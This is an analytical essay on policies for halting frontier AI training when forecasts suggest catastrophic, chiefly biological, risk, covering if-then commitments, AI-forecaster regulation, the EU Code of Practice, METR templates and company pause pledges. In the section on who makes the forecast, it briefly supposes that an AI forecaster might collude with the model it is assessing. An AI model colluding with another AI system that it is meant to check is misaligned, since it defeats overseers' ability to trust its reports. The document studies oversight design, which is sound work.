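Some people would require protections only once a model has, or nearly has, the dangerous ability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky proposes that developers commit to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment or development until they do. In one of his examples, a model could give someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer should not deploy such a model, or even store it, without strong protections.

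This approach has a political advantage because people who expect such a model soon and people who think it will never exist can accept the same commitment, which requires little unless the ability appears. It also avoids halts based on forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

Whether waiting is wise depends mostly on whether a later halt would prevent as much harm as an earlier one. It might if the weights are secure and the tests are quick. Waiting is much riskier if someone could steal the model after it gains the ability but before testers find out. Karnofsky allows for this by having developers act when tests suggest that the ability is close, and expects that they would probably have to pause further development then. Judging that an ability is close is a short-range forecast, so the disagreement with people who want to halt earlier is about how far ahead a forecast can be trusted.

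Others would make the developer show that a run is safe before it starts. Who has the burden of proof matters most when forecasters disagree. Suppose the break-even probability is 10% and reasonable estimates of p range from 3% to 30%. If the developer has to prove safety, it must halt because it can't rule out 30%, but if the government has to prove danger, the run goes ahead because p could be 3%. The formula avoids this problem by using one best estimate, but someone still has to decide whose estimate to use.

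The best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence, but safety is hard to prove. *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), by Computer Weekly, quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that new capabilities are often difficult to predict, "even for developers". A frontier developer can no longer point to low biology scores, so it would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough, or that high scores don't lead to real help. Hardly any frontier run could meet a strict standard of proof.

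Several companies accepted a mild version of this burden in 2025, when they added safeguards to finished models because they could not rule out danger, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). Safeguards cost far less than a halt, so a much lower probability of danger is enough to justify them. A company can consistently hold that "we cannot rule it out" justifies adding filters to a chatbot but not cancelling a training run.

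Another objection is that nobody has established the biological risk. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues argued that research was at an early stage, often speculative and limited in its methods, and that the literature did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time. The Active Site trial has since given the sceptics some support. But findings about the models of 2024 are weak evidence about a model that has not yet been trained, and a risk can have a probability above 10% without being established.

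The sceptics have a stronger argument about L. Karnofsky concedes that strict controls on materials and DNA synthesis could make weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. If those controls kept L below 2 units in the example, no forecast of capability, however confident, could justify a halt. The sceptics usually call for better research, which is also a sensible response to the uncertainty. Further laboratory trials could change the estimate of p for every developer.

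### Halting on a conditional forecast

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that governments act on forecasts of the harm itself. An outside agency would run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specific disasters over periods of one to twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. A probability above a set level would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause on further frontier development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period. Developers above a certain size would also need permission for training runs whose forecast risk was too high.

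To be usable, each of these forecasts has to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. Abaluck imagines OpenAI releasing a future model, GPT-7, to the general public before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards, and asks whether a biological incident will kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause. A halt before training would need a similar question that starts from the training plan instead of the release.

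Abaluck argues that tests of existing models can miss the danger, because developers may be measuring the wrong abilities or may detect the right ones too late. Forecasters with inside access could react to a new algorithm or a surprising snapshot within days. AI forecasters are also improving. Abaluck's analysis of a public forecasting benchmark found that the best are now about as accurate as the general public's median forecast, though still less accurate than superforecasters. Under the proposal, superforecasters would work alongside AI forecasters until the AI forecasters catch up.

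But doing well on ordinary questions is little evidence that a model can forecast rare disasters accurately. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. If the true risk of a disaster is 1% and a model forecasts 3%, its expected score is worse by only 0.0004 (0.02²). The gap between two of the language models in Abaluck's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is 0.015, almost 40 times as large. A model could overstate every catastrophic risk threefold and still do very well on the benchmark. But a regulator with a 2% limit who relied on the 3% forecast would halt a training run whose true risk was below the limit.

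Abaluck would check the forecasters' accuracy on more frequent events, such as release dates, security incidents and the scores of unreleased models on virology tests. This would provide good evidence about p, at least if the threshold is a test score, but much less about L, because people who forecast ordinary events well have disagreed widely about catastrophic risk.

A conditional forecast also leaves out the risk that would remain if the developer halted. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1.5% if a developer trains its next model and 1.2% if it halts, because rivals will continue. A regulator that sees only the 1.5% might order a halt that removes just a fifth of the risk. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of how different interventions would change the risk are more relevant to the decision, but expects them to depend heavily on the details of each intervention. Abaluck also leaves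 the level of risk that should trigger a pause for later work, and gives only an extreme case, a 10% chance of human extinction within a year, as clearly requiring immediate action.

### Who makes the forecast

The developer usually has the best information and the strongest reason to report a low risk. If it bore the whole cost of a halt but only a tenth of the harm, its break-even probability in the example would be 100%, compared with 10% for society as a whole, so it would always prefer to go ahead.

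A developer could avoid a halt without lying. Suppose the forecast is 60, with a standard error of 10, and the threshold is 70. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 16%, which justifies a halt. If the developer lowers the forecast to 57 and the standard error to 8, the chance falls to 5%, and the run can go ahead. Both changes are well within the range of honest disagreement, and an auditor who looked at only one of them would probably accept it.

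Other forecasters also have incentives. A rival benefits if the leading company has to stop. Government officials may fear blame for a disaster they allowed more than blame for lost benefits, so they may lean towards high estimates. Outside testers who depend on a company for access may lean towards low ones.

One protection is for the developer to register the test, the formula, the source of the standard error and the break-even probability before it fits the curve for a new run and sees the result. An outside group could then repeat the calculation. If it reached a different decision, the two would at least know which assumption they disagreed about.

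It would be harder to ensure that the developer shared all its evidence. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties for concealment, including criminal liability and the loss of permission to train frontier models. To protect trade secrets, the AI forecasters would run in a secure environment and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. The agency would use models from several companies without telling developers which ones, since a forecaster might otherwise collude with the model it was assessing. Developers could also run internal prediction markets, giving employees money to bet on what the next model will do. This might reveal doubts that employees would not put in a report to management.

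Halts make a forecaster's record harder to judge. If a forecast of danger stops a run, nobody finds out what the model could have done, so the regulator can see mistakes in the runs it allowed but can't identify false alarms. A forecaster who always predicted danger could not be proved wrong. Regulators should therefore also score forecasters on runs that go ahead, using results such as the biology score of a snapshot taken early in training.

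Few companies have anyone in a position to challenge the forecast internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

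### What the EU's code requires

The European Union has the most developed official provisions on forecasts. Its AI Act imposes additional duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security, and does not list Meta.

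The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to divide serious risks into measurable tiers based mainly on what models can do. Chemical and biological weapons are among the risks they must cover. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimates go into the company's safety framework, which it must share in full with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

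The Code also allows companies to draw on surveys and pooled forecasts made with other developers. Pooling could help because each company knows the results of only its own small training runs, and an average would be less sensitive to one company's optimism. But it would not remove a bias that all of them shared, and every developer has some reason to expect the next tier later rather than sooner.

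A date is less useful than a forecast for a particular run, because a company could correctly estimate that it will reach the next tier in the second half of 2027 without saying which of three planned runs will get there. The Code's rules on whether to proceed partly make up for this. A company may continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If the company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, which comes close to requiring a halt based on a forecast.

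In practice the Code leaves the company a great deal of freedom. It requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but only lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses. The company also sets its own risk tiers and standard of acceptable risk. It may express risk in words such as "moderate", so it doesn't have to state a probability that the AI Office could compare with later results.

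The AI Office may also lack the people to make its own forecasts. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that no one at the office had the job of following frontier developments and working out what they meant for its work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and a much larger staff.

Some company frameworks have clauses that let the company proceed if a rival has already released a potentially unsafe model. A company using such a clause is in effect arguing that a in the formula is close to zero. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with the Code's signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If every company used them to keep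 going, none would halt, even though a joint halt might avert most of the harm.

The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law and impose fines since August 2, 2026. Late that month it asked companies for information about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. A request for information does not imply that a company has broken the law.

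### METR's templates

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a draft policy called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which companies behind the leading developers can adapt. Companies that adopt it would fit scaling laws to forecast how much training compute their models would need to cross the warning levels on tests such as ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. They would share these forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

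The calculation turns a downstream scaling law around. If the log-odds of a score rise by β for each tenfold increase in compute, then

allowed increase in compute = 10^((threshold − current) / β)

with both scores in log-odds. Suppose the current model scores 45%, the warning level is 65% and β is 1. The next model could use 6.6 times as much compute before reaching the level. But if β were 1.3, the limit would be 4.3 times, and if it were 0.7, nearly 15 times. A moderate error in the slope thus becomes a very large error in the compute limit. An auditor who wanted to be safe would have to use the steepest plausible slope and would still have no protection against a sudden jump or a better training recipe.

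Once a company approaches the frontier, the same template would require a safety case before each increase in scale. The company would have to use test results and scaling laws to show that the next model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. A third party would have to approve the case, and the company would have to halt before training beyond what the case allows. Of the policies compared here, this one most clearly places the burden of proof on the developer. METR notes that these parts of the template may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models.

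METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based largely on the EU's Code, makes security its main condition. Before developing a model that could significantly help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, a company would need security good enough to stop most malicious attackers. To know when this rule applies, the company would have to predict the model's capability. The draft presumes that a model is in this tier if it matches the biology scores of certain 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, unless other evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. A developer could now cite the Active Site trial to argue that matching Opus 4's scores is not enough to put a model in the tier. The draft also suggests a further tier for models that help experts, which is the threshold the leading companies now need to forecast, but does not define it.

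### Company pledges to pause

In 2024 all three leading developers said they would hold back development in some circumstances. As Karnofsky recorded at the time, OpenAI said it would not further develop a model whose risk remained Critical after safeguards. It also said it would strengthen security if a model reached High risk or if it forecast that one would. Anthropic committed to pause as needed until it had the required protections. Google DeepMind said it would pause development or add other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. OpenAI's security pledge relied most explicitly on a forecast, but it called for preparation rather than a halt.

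Stelling and colleagues found that by 2025 most company frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could make or veto the decision. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Unless a company defines this, outsiders cannot work out the probability at which it should halt.

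The companies have sometimes postponed training runs anyway, as OpenAI did in 2026 with its largest reinforcement-learning run and Anthropic did with its next pre-training run. Neither case concerned biological or chemical weapons. These cases show that a frontier developer can postpone a run, at least briefly, but not how it would respond to a 15% forecast of crossing CB-2.

Laws that enforce companies' own policies may lead companies to make vaguer pledges. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its published framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Breaking a promise to halt whenever an outside forecaster puts the risk above 10% would be much easier to prove than breaking a promise to consider a pause where appropriate.
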